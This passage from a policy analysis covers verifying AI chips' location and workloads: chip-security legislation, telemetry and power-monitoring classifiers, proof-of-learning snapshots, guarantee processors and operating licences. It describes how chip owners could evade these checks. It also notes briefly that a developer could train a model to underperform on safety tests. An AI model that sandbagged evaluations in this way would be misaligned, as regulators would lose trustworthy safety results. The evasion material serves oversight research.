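For chips that cannot take an update, the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests adding hardware that confirms their location. It also says inspections could begin almost immediately with existing technology if the countries involved agreed. Neither would do much about chips already in China. Their owners have no reason to install an update or admit an inspector, so a new system would mainly affect future sales.

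### Cheating

An owner can attack a timed check in several ways. The simplest is to delay the replies, but this cannot make a distant chip look close. An unusually fast private connection can defeat a limit based on normal internet speeds, though not one based on the speed of light. An attacker could also take control of a landmark server and falsify its measurements, so the system's security depends partly on the people who run these servers.

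The most serious threat is that somebody with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, and another machine could then reply in its place from an approved location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by the characteristics of their hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype identified chips already in its data with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A regulator would need to tell millions of chips apart, and at that scale even a very low error rate would produce many false matches.

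The security needed depends on who is trying to cheat. IAPS separates companies that have little to gain from cheating, groups that will spend a lot but want to avoid discovery, and governments that do not care about being discovered. Most smuggling companies are probably in the second group. IAPS thought a timed check combined with a registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most of them, but probably not for a state. A treaty between the United States and China would need a check that could withstand a government's best engineers, and the H100 prototype is far from showing that it could.

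### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working large-scale system. It checks locations by timing messages between the chips and Nvidia's servers, much as in the Singapore example. According to Martin, the software is open source and also uses cryptography to confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip.

Unlike CSET's design, the tool relies on servers run by Nvidia, which creates the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid. Its 100,000 or more chips are also fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 and 2025. BIS audits will give officials some chance to check the tool's records, but they will not reveal chips that were never enrolled.

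Foreign neoclouds are sensible customers to start with, given the suspicions about Megaspeed, but a smuggler could instead buy through a university or a small reseller, and nobody will notice those chips are missing if no registry lists them.

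## The US Chip Security Act: what it requires and where it stands

Nvidia currently decides which of its customers must run Fleet Intelligence. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require some kind of check on nearly every AI data-centre chip that leaves the United States or changes hands abroad. It has probably come closer to becoming American law than any other proposal for checking on chips after their sale. Negotiators included it in the annual defence bill text released on 8 December 2026, but as of 9 December neither chamber of Congress had voted on that text.

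The bill's wording has changed a good deal since May 2025. In June 2026, its House sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The negotiators may have changed some of its details before December.

### Which chips, which companies and when

The June text covers chips and computers in the export categories for advanced AI hardware, including 3A090 and 4A090, if the designer made or marketed them for data centres. Ordinary central processors and network switches are exempt. Each covered product would need a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as an inspection. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted the product to a "destination of concern". These destinations are countries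 under an American arms embargo, such as China, and any other country the Secretary of Commerce adds.

The Secretary would decide which companies must do the checking. The bill does not direct the Secretary to involve factories that only manufacture chips, so TSMC would probably have no duties under it, while Nvidia could. The bill also does not cover chips inside the United States, so it would reveal nothing about the chips ByteDance rents in American data centres and would not help enforce a compute threshold against an American developer at home.

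If the President signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would begin assessing possible mechanisms that day and would have to report to Congress within 210 days, by 29 July 2027. It would have to propose regulations by 27 September and issue the final rule by the end of 2027, which leaves about three months to collect and respond to comments. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter would be about two and a half times as large by the end of 2027.

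Many chips would therefore reach foreign buyers before the rule took effect. The 2025 versions required a mechanism "before" a chip was exported or transferred. The June text drops that word, and it is unclear whether the owner of a chip exported before the rule took effect would have to do anything unless the chip changed hands again.

### From fitted chips to a choice of methods

The version of the *Chip Security Act* that Huizenga introduced in the US House of Representatives in May 2025 was shorter and stricter. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every covered product be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. It did not name a method, but "outfitted" suggests a mechanism in the chip or attached to it.

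A draft of 15 July 2025, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by" and extended the deadline to a year. It also added a list of acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic certifications, by a company with its headquarters in the United States or by its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for
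- timed checks using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary thinks can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The next month's draft, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept this list almost unchanged. It was still unfinished and included a drafter's bracketed question about what record the bill required anyone to keep.

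By March 2026 the purpose of the mechanism had changed too. The 2025 versions called for location verification, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version required only a check on whether a chip had gone to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June text weakened the duty again by limiting it to what the Commerce Department recommends in its own report to Congress. If the report recommended inspections alone, the rule could require nothing more.

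| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location | Detect diversion to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Methods listed | None | Audits, certifications, timed checks, others | The same, with more companies able to certify |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Left to the Commerce Department |
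| Study of workload verification | Yes | No | Not by name |
| Improved mechanisms after the study | Compulsory if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Compulsory if the Secretary identifies any | Left to the Secretary |
| Clause on kill switches | No | Yes | Yes |

There are good reasons for some of these changes. Even optimistic researchers thought a firmware update would take about six months, so the original deadline left no time to test it. Inspections also suit data centres that are offline. The June text lets the Secretary set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company's site in Germany might only have to certify its stock, while a new reseller in Malaysia might have to run timed checks.

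Certification is the weakest option on the list. To strengthen it, the June text requires the American company to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. But the text also accepts certifications from any other organisation the Secretary considers reliable, and the condition about control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, a gap the final rule would have to close.

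Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, criticises the inspections for being only "periodic". An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, so Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits like those used for nuclear sites. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests that this is a real danger. However, the bill would not prevent the Commerce Department from including surprise visits in its rule. Rehman also points out that the deadlines are upper limits, so the department could act much sooner.

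Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The timing is consistent with this, since the July draft appeared in the same month as the trade associations' letter to the Foreign Affairs Committee, but it does not show who asked for the change.

### What companies must report

The May and August 2025 versions required anyone with an export licence for a covered chip to report promptly to BIS after obtaining "credible information" that the chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to.

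Under the June text, the final rule "may include a reporting requirement" but does not have to. If the Commerce Department included one, a company would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. The company would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. It would also have to report evidence of tampering.

This would be stricter than the earlier duty in one respect, because a failed check is harder for a seller to ignore than credible information is to avoid by not asking questions. But the new wording concerns the country a chip is in and no longer mentions the wrong user, so a chip that stayed in Singapore while a Chinese shell company used it would pass.

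The Commerce Department could also look for such users by keeping a record of each covered chip, with its location and current user, which all the versions allow. The 2025 versions let it demand information for this record only from licence holders. The June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. The department would not have to use this power, but using it fully would create a chip registry.

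### The study of further mechanisms

In addition to its location requirements, the May 2025 bill required the Commerce Department to study, within a year, workload verification, ways to prevent tampering, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the department found any of these measures appropriate, it had to make them compulsory within two more years.

By August 2025, the list no longer included workload verification or chip modification. The June 2026 text still requires a study of tamper prevention, due within two years and repeated annually for three years. It also allows the Secretary to examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, so the department could study workload verification but would not have to.

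For each method, the study must estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of introducing new security flaws, and how much someone would have to spend to defeat the method on a large scale. The last estimate can be compared with the profit from smuggling. A check that costs $100 per chip to defeat would hardly deter anyone from smuggling chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

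The Secretary could then require improved mechanisms within two years of the study, but would not have to require any. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the first improvements might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

### Kill switches and geofencing

The July 2025 draft introduced a clause that addresses Nvidia's main security objection. Under the June 2026 wording, the section does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means a function that stops or restricts a chip when it leaves an approved area.

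A chip that failed its check under this bill would therefore normally keep running. BIS would have to investigate and act against the people responsible, as it does now. This would protect honest owners from losing a data centre because of a network fault, but it would also let a smuggler who gets a chip to China keep using it.

The clause says only that the bill does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, which is narrower than a ban. Another clause preserves the Commerce Department's other powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Whether those powers would allow the department to make a kill switch compulsory is a separate legal question. Congress could also require one in a later law, and Representative Foster's planned bill on operating licences would move towards such a requirement.

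The same part of the bill does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical hardware changes. This should reassure manufacturers that they would not have to redesign their chips. Chips without a protected key would therefore probably need inspections or certifications instead of timed checks.

The Secretary could waive the requirements only if the mechanisms were found to put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security. The Secretary would also have to find that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Congress would get 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision. The August 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but the department first had to try extending American export rules to the foreign chips.

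### The 2027 defence bill

After the committee approved the bill in March, its supporters looked for a larger bill to attach it to. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces each year, was an obvious choice because Congress nearly always passes it. By July there was a plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures aimed at China. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

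The defence bill was unusually controversial in 2026. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war in Iran. The close vote is therefore poor evidence of how members felt about chips.

Interest in the chip measures grew in the autumn, as lawmakers scrutinised China's access to Nvidia's products. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) connects this to revelations that Jensen Huang had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

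Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, the day Huang testified to the committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Huang argued that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American technology, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

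Five days later, Representative Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, released the negotiated text, which is more than 4,000 pages long. Its formal title is the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the bill keeps the Chip Security Act's central requirement, that exported data-centre AI chips have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The requirement could apply to Nvidia chips bought by South Korean companies, the newspaper notes, so friendly countries would not be automatically exempt.

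The other two measures concern what China can buy. The AI Overwatch Act would make the Commerce Department refuse every licence to sell chips above a performance limit to companies from China and other countries of concern. It would also freeze that limit for 18 months, blocking sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least that long. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, including some of ASML's lithography machines, and extend American controls to allies' equipment if their governments did not adopt similar rules.

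The package would also require a licence when companies from countries of concern make large-scale remote use of advanced chips abroad. According to Busan Ilbo, this would cover the use itself, whereas BIS's November rule controls the movement of the chips. Another provision would give officials 210 days to decide whether to put export restrictions on the operators of fake-account networks that collect an AI model's answers in bulk to train a rival model.

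Techkoll reports that the text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and that Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days. The Chip Security Act was not law on that date, because the bill still needed final votes in both chambers and the President's signature.

### A server that stops replying in Malaysia

Suppose the June 2026 provisions became law and the Commerce Department chose timed checks for Malaysia. A cloud company near Kuala Lumpur imports a server with eight Blackwell chips under an American licence. Six months later, the chips stop replying to the landmark server.

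Somebody then has to find out why, but the June text does not specify who. It could be Nvidia, the company that exported the server or the Malaysian owner. The department must ask for public comments on this before it writes the final rule. If Nvidia ran the landmark server, it might notice the failure first, but it would have to tell the exporter if the exporter had the duty to investigate. The responsible company would get a "reasonable time" to check or repair the connection, which could mean a few days or several months.

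If an engineer found a faulty firewall and fixed it in time, BIS might never hear about the failure. It might not hear about a lasting failure either if the department had left the reporting requirement out of its rule. BIS would learn from a report only that nobody could confirm the server was outside the destinations of concern, not where it was. A single server that stops responding is more likely to be broken than smuggled. After a report, BIS could ask the exporter and owner for their records, or try to verify the location itself.

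If the server turned up in Shenzhen, BIS could treat the diversion as a violation of export law and pursue the people who arranged it, but the chips would keep working. If the server turned up in Bangkok, the move might break the conditions of its licence. But Thailand is not under an American arms embargo, so the mechanism would not have to detect the move unless the Secretary had added Thailand to the list.

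If the department had chosen an annual inspection instead of a timed check, nearly a year could pass before anyone noticed that the server was gone. Malaysian privacy law might also limit what data the owner could send abroad, and the department would have to propose how to deal with such laws.

The June text also does not say how a failed check should affect the customer's next order. BIS could delay the licence until someone finds the server, or grant it on the assumption that the server is broken.

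## Can a regulator know what a chip is computing?

A chip in an approved data centre could pass every location check under the Chip Security Act while training a model that breaks a legal limit. To enforce a rule on training, a regulator also needs evidence of what the chip has computed. That evidence could come from the chip itself, from records that inspectors check later, or from sensors on the cables around it. Experiments in 2026 showed that fairly simple measurements are usually enough to distinguish training from other work. Nobody has yet shown how to determine how much compute went into a particular model if the owner won't cooperate.

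### What the regulator has to establish

If a law forbids training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP without permission, the regulator has to find out how much compute the developer used, which model it went into, and whether the developer has left anything out. A data centre's total could lawfully exceed 10^26 FLOP if the developer trained twenty models with 10^25 FLOP each, so the regulator needs more than the total. An honest account of one model is not enough either, because the same data centre might have trained another that nobody reported.

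*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a confidential declaration in which the developer lists its large clusters and what it ran on them. The regulator checks that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large jobs, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A developer can cheat by getting past any one of these checks, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Registries and inspections help to find undeclared clusters, but the other three checks concern what happens inside declared ones.

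The usual approach there is compute accounting, in which the regulator adds up the declared work and checks whether the remaining capacity is enough for a violation. A data centre with 40,000 of the chips in the earlier example provides 86.4 million chip-hours over 90 days, and the 10^26 FLOP run needs about 69 million. If the operator can prove that it used 80 million to answer customers' questions, the remaining 6.4 million are far too few for that run. They would still be enough to train a model with about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would break the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

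The calculation is only as reliable as the evidence for the 80 million. An operator that had actually used 15 million for its customers could have completed the forbidden run and presented the same accounts.

### Counters on the chip

The easiest evidence to collect is what the chip already measures. The H100 keeps a running total of its operations, which is close to what a compute threshold requires, but the total does not show which model the operations were for. According to Ansari, other counters track the chip's instructions and the traffic on its links to other chips and the rest of the server.

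In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from nine readings, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Nvidia's chips provide these readings without slowing down. The researchers ran 162 different jobs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time, and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training.

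Unlike the older studies, this one also tested disguised jobs. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds devising disguises and improving the classifier in response. They tested each of the resulting 20 families of disguise on a classifier that had not been trained on that family. Average accuracy was about 92%, but five families brought it below 90%, and on the hardest jobs it fell as low as 43%. Training is difficult to hide partly because of the backward pass, the step that works out how to change the model. That pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forward, and the extra work uses energy.

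These results are encouraging for a cloud company that wants to check on its customers, because a customer controls its own programs but not the software that runs the machine, whereas an owner controls both. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an owner could invent the readings or replay a set from a lawful job, and that a better classifier would not solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. Their results apply to an owner only if the hardware stops the owner from switching off the counters or altering their readings.

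### Attestation and its security record

A chip could protect its readings by signing them inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The H100 has one. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory, and the chip checks its firmware's signature when it starts. It can then send a signed report of its state to a similar protected area in the server's main processor.

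Baker and colleagues describe how a developer and a regulator could use such a chip without revealing their secrets to each other. The developer encrypts its model and the regulator encrypts a safety test. The hardware decrypts the model and the test only for a program that both sides have agreed on. The regulator gets a signed result, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted similar confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private computing.

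The same method could produce a certificate that a model came from particular code and data. But a certificate for one job does not show that the chip did no others, since the owner could leave a forbidden job unreported. Baker and colleagues suggest firmware that issues a certificate for everything the chip does and that the owner cannot turn off. They add that this firmware would have difficulty identifying a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, if the owner had deliberately obscured them.

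These features have a mixed security record at best. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, the protected area in Intel's processors, by inferring secrets from side effects of the computation or by disturbing the processor so that it makes mistakes. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Security has improved elsewhere. By 2024, the publicly known ways to bypass an iPhone's start-up checks worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them for several years.

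A manufacturer can fix some flaws with new firmware, but fixing a flaw in the silicon means replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The H100's designers also built its security features to protect a customer's data in a shared data centre, not to resist the chip's owner. A RAND report that Ansari quotes found that these features do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack, and an owner who wants to cheat a regulator can spend months attacking the chip in a laboratory.

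Attestation would also have to cover thousands of chips working on one model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that used several of them, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. Ansari repeated this in April 2026 but relied on the 2025 report, so the repetition is not evidence about Nvidia's newer chips. Even full support for the eight chips in a server would fall far short of attesting a run on 32,000 chips.

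Cryptographic proofs let a developer show that it did a computation correctly without anyone having to trust the hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a proof takes hundreds of seconds per answer for models with billions of parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a few randomly chosen steps, but it applies to answers from a finished model rather than to training. For training, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives only small-scale measurements of the resources that proofs require.

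### Snapshots that inspectors can check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that relies on inspectors as well as the chip. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a portion of the weights, which the scheme uses as a fingerprint.

1. At random moments the chip's firmware briefly pauses the work and copies the weights into storage that the owner keeps.
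2. The firmware also calculates a hash of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly differ if any of the weights did, and saves it where the owner cannot change it.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and full copies of the model at intervals.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read the hashes.
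5. For each hash, the owner has to produce the matching weights and a transcript that accounts for them.

The regulator would learn from a genuine transcript how much compute the training run took and what kind of model it produced. If a hash matched no declared run, the regulator would know that the owner had left something out.

The inspectors cannot repeat a whole training run to check its transcript, because that would cost as much as the original. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was theirs. The inspectors take a saved copy of the model, train it for k more steps on the listed data and compare the result with the next saved copy. They accept the segment if

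‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the developer's copy, W′ is the inspectors' copy and the bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance, ε, is needed because repeating the same training on the same kind of chip gives slightly different numbers.

The main weakness of proof-of-learning is forgery, and other researchers have found ways to fool it. Jia and colleagues had in mind a forger who steals a model and has to invent its training history. A regulator faces a more capable one, because a dishonest developer has the true history to work from and might spend more on faking a history than it spent on the training. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. This doesn't work easily for reinforcement learning in which the model's own attempts supply the data.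 Shavit left a provably secure method to later research, and in 2026 Ansari found no system that could handle leading training runs at a reasonable cost.

### How many chips to inspect

The sampling is on firmer ground, and the sum is the same as for chips sent to an embassy for inspection. If 1% of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them by choosing n chips at random, where

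0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They have to inspect 299 chips. That number is almost the same whether the owner has 100,000 chips or ten million, because it depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the total.

A chip that took part is useful evidence only if it saved a snapshot. Shavit assumed one snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that a chip saves at least one in 30 days is then 1 − e^−3, or about 95%, which raises the number of chips needed to 314.

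A developer could divide the run among several owners so that each contributes only a small share. To address this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool. The 32,000 chips in the 10^26 FLOP run are 0.16% of a stock of 20 million, so inspectors would need to check about 1,970 chips over the 90 days, or roughly 650 a month. Spreading the run over a year would hardly help the developer. The run would need only 7,900 chips, but these would go through about twelve monthly samples instead of three, so inspectors would still need to check about 650 chips a month. For MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would need to check about 65,000 a month.

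These figures slightly understate the inspectors' task. A snapshot from before the run passes the limit can't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that reach at least twice the limit, and a regulator who wanted to catch smaller violations would have to inspect more chips.

Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch runs of around 10^25 FLOP with 90% probability in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The total computing power in this example is close to today's real stock, but the example assumes that every chip runs the logging firmware, and many of the chips already in use may never be able to.

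Some chips would also need an exemption, because scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, which produces no model weights to record. Shavit conceded that there was no reliable way to tell such jobs from training. The classifiers of 2026 partly solve this problem.

### Guarantee processors

Petrie and colleagues propose adding a second processor next to each AI chip to keep an independent record. In their design, called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), this "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and everything outside it. It can read the instructions and data that pass in both directions, and it encrypts and signs what leaves. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

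The two processors share an enclosure with a tamper-detection system. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the system erases the private key and any other secrets inside, so the device can no longer sign anything. A stricter version would also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it. The detection system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

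Guarantee processors could recognise each other's signatures, so thousands of them could combine their records of a single training run. They could certify that training a model took less than 10^26 FLOP without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify the result of a safety test or the training method, or confirm that a given set of chips had never trained a model above the limit. This last claim matters most because it covers work that a developer might leave out. Petrie and colleagues also describe versions that block forbidden work and so act as a form of operating licence.

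Because rival governments would have to trust the same device, its design would be open source, and all sides could monitor how factories made the enclosures and processors.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is possible, but they concede that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and on the complexity of the rules they can support. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Even a correctly certified test score could mislead the regulator if the developer had trained the model to do badly on the test, a problem they call very difficult and unsolved. They also expect flexHEGs to govern only the most advanced AI.

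Ansari raises two engineering problems. A single enclosure is easier to protect than circuits scattered across a chip, but an attacker who breaks through it defeats the whole system. Passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor also reduces performance, and nobody has published an estimate of how much. As of April 2026, nobody had built a flexHEG and tested it against physical attack.

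### Sensors on the power supply

For treaties between rivals, Baker and colleagues also consider separate devices that both sides could examine and then attach to existing equipment. Some of these have reached the prototype stage.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, counting idling as one. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The main sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip updated the model's weights.

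The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed it down by between 28% and 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule for detecting the drop in current raised that rate to at least 98%. The owner cannot fake these readings in software, but an inspector has to enter the building to install the probe and make sure nobody interferes with it.

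A classifier of this kind has to learn from examples of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that learns only from recordings of permitted work and treats anything different as suspicious. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 32,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour, so a regulator would presumably respond only when many chips raised the alarm together.

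The method depends heavily on the original recording. Inspectors who forget to record some permitted work soon notice the mistake, because the monitor raises constant alarms. But Kimpson found that if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations with a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data,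 with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The strongest of eight disguises hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, disguised training also needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result, which would raise the 69 million chip-hours in the earlier example to between 133 million and 253 million. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

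Power sensors are best suited to enforcing a ban on all training at a site. If a data centre may lawfully train models below a threshold, its power readings will show the pattern of training every day, and the regulator will still have to find out whether the work went into ten small models or one large one.

### Network monitors and trusted data centres

A regulator can learn more about a job from the data passing between servers than from its electricity use. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that record a random sample of this traffic. Inspectors could then compare the sample with the traffic the declared work should have produced. The analysis would have to take place somewhere that protects the developer's secrets.

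*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the monitor at the edge of the data centre. The device hashes all data entering or leaving and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors later select some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work to check whether the results match. If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

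An operator could still train a forbidden model inside the building, but could not send it out through the monitored cables without leaving a record. To prevent hidden messages, the device also changes the data's timing and rewrites parts of its labels that a sender could use as a code. The operator can use a passive optical splitter to watch the line that carries the hashes and confirm that nothing else reaches the inspectors. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

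Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would not detect a hidden radio link or someone walking out with a disk, so the site would also need physical monitoring. The operator would have to store all the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement required.

Both this design and Shavit's need a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors can re-run a developer's work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and secure the computers, so the developer could not rig the results. The developer's side would control what leaves the building, so the inspectors could not take the model.

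The trusted site could be fairly small, since repeating 1% of the 10^26 FLOP run would occupy about 320 chips for 90 days. The hard part is persuading both sides that the site is secure, because it would handle some of each side's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Ansari's ratings

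Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware by how close they were to practical use, and separately judged how well each would suit domestic law, a deal between two countries, a wider treaty and voluntary action by companies. The table gives examples from each level of readiness and shows the readiness of the six mechanisms that Ansari puts at the core of a treaty.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples | Core treaty mechanisms |
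|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Operators' usage data, rough power monitoring, inspections, export controls | Physical inspection; some supply-chain controls |
| Near term | Customer identity checks, chip registries, timed location checks | Fuller supply-chain controls |
| Needs research | Attestation of workloads, on-chip metering, proof of training | On-chip metering; proof of training; flexHEGs; off-switches |
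| Speculative | Training runs that several governments must approve | None |

Domestic regulators can do a good deal with the methods in the top two rows because they can compel companies to cooperate and punish those that lie. A treaty body has less power over a government that cheats, so it needs stronger technical evidence. Four of Ansari's six core treaty mechanisms still need research. The exceptions, inspections and supply-chain controls, are far better at counting chips and locating data centres than at showing what a chip has computed.

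The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some ratings may already be out of date. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Rahman and Tajdari reported evasion tests two months later, and the power studies followed in the autumn. These results strengthen the case for classifiers and power monitoring, but metering, proof of training and flexHEGs are no closer to use than they were in April.

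Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If the companies started in January 2027, the mechanisms would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Power sensors and network monitors could be in place sooner, because they can be added to chips that owners already have.

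## Can a chip be made to refuse unlicensed work, and is that safe?

A regulator may learn from a location check or a workload record that somebody has broken a rule, but the chips keep running while it investigates. An operating licence would stop them without an investigation, because each chip would need a new permit to keep working. Engineers could probably build a simple version for some existing chips within about a year. But whoever issues the permits could also shut down a data centre in another country, which gives foreign buyers a reason to refuse such chips.

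### How an operating licence works

Like RAND, CNAS (2024) proposed licences of this kind in January 2024 and argued that they do not require secret monitoring of users or insecure "back doors" in the hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out how a manufacturer could add a minimal version through a firmware update.

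The licence is a small file that identifies one chip, has its own number and sets how much work the chip may do.

1. When the chip starts, or has used up its allowance, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the regulator signed it, and that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number and adds the new allowance to a meter.
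4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it sends a message asking for one and does no more work.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, and gives an example of a licence for 10^15 of them. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up that licence in just under a week:

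10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

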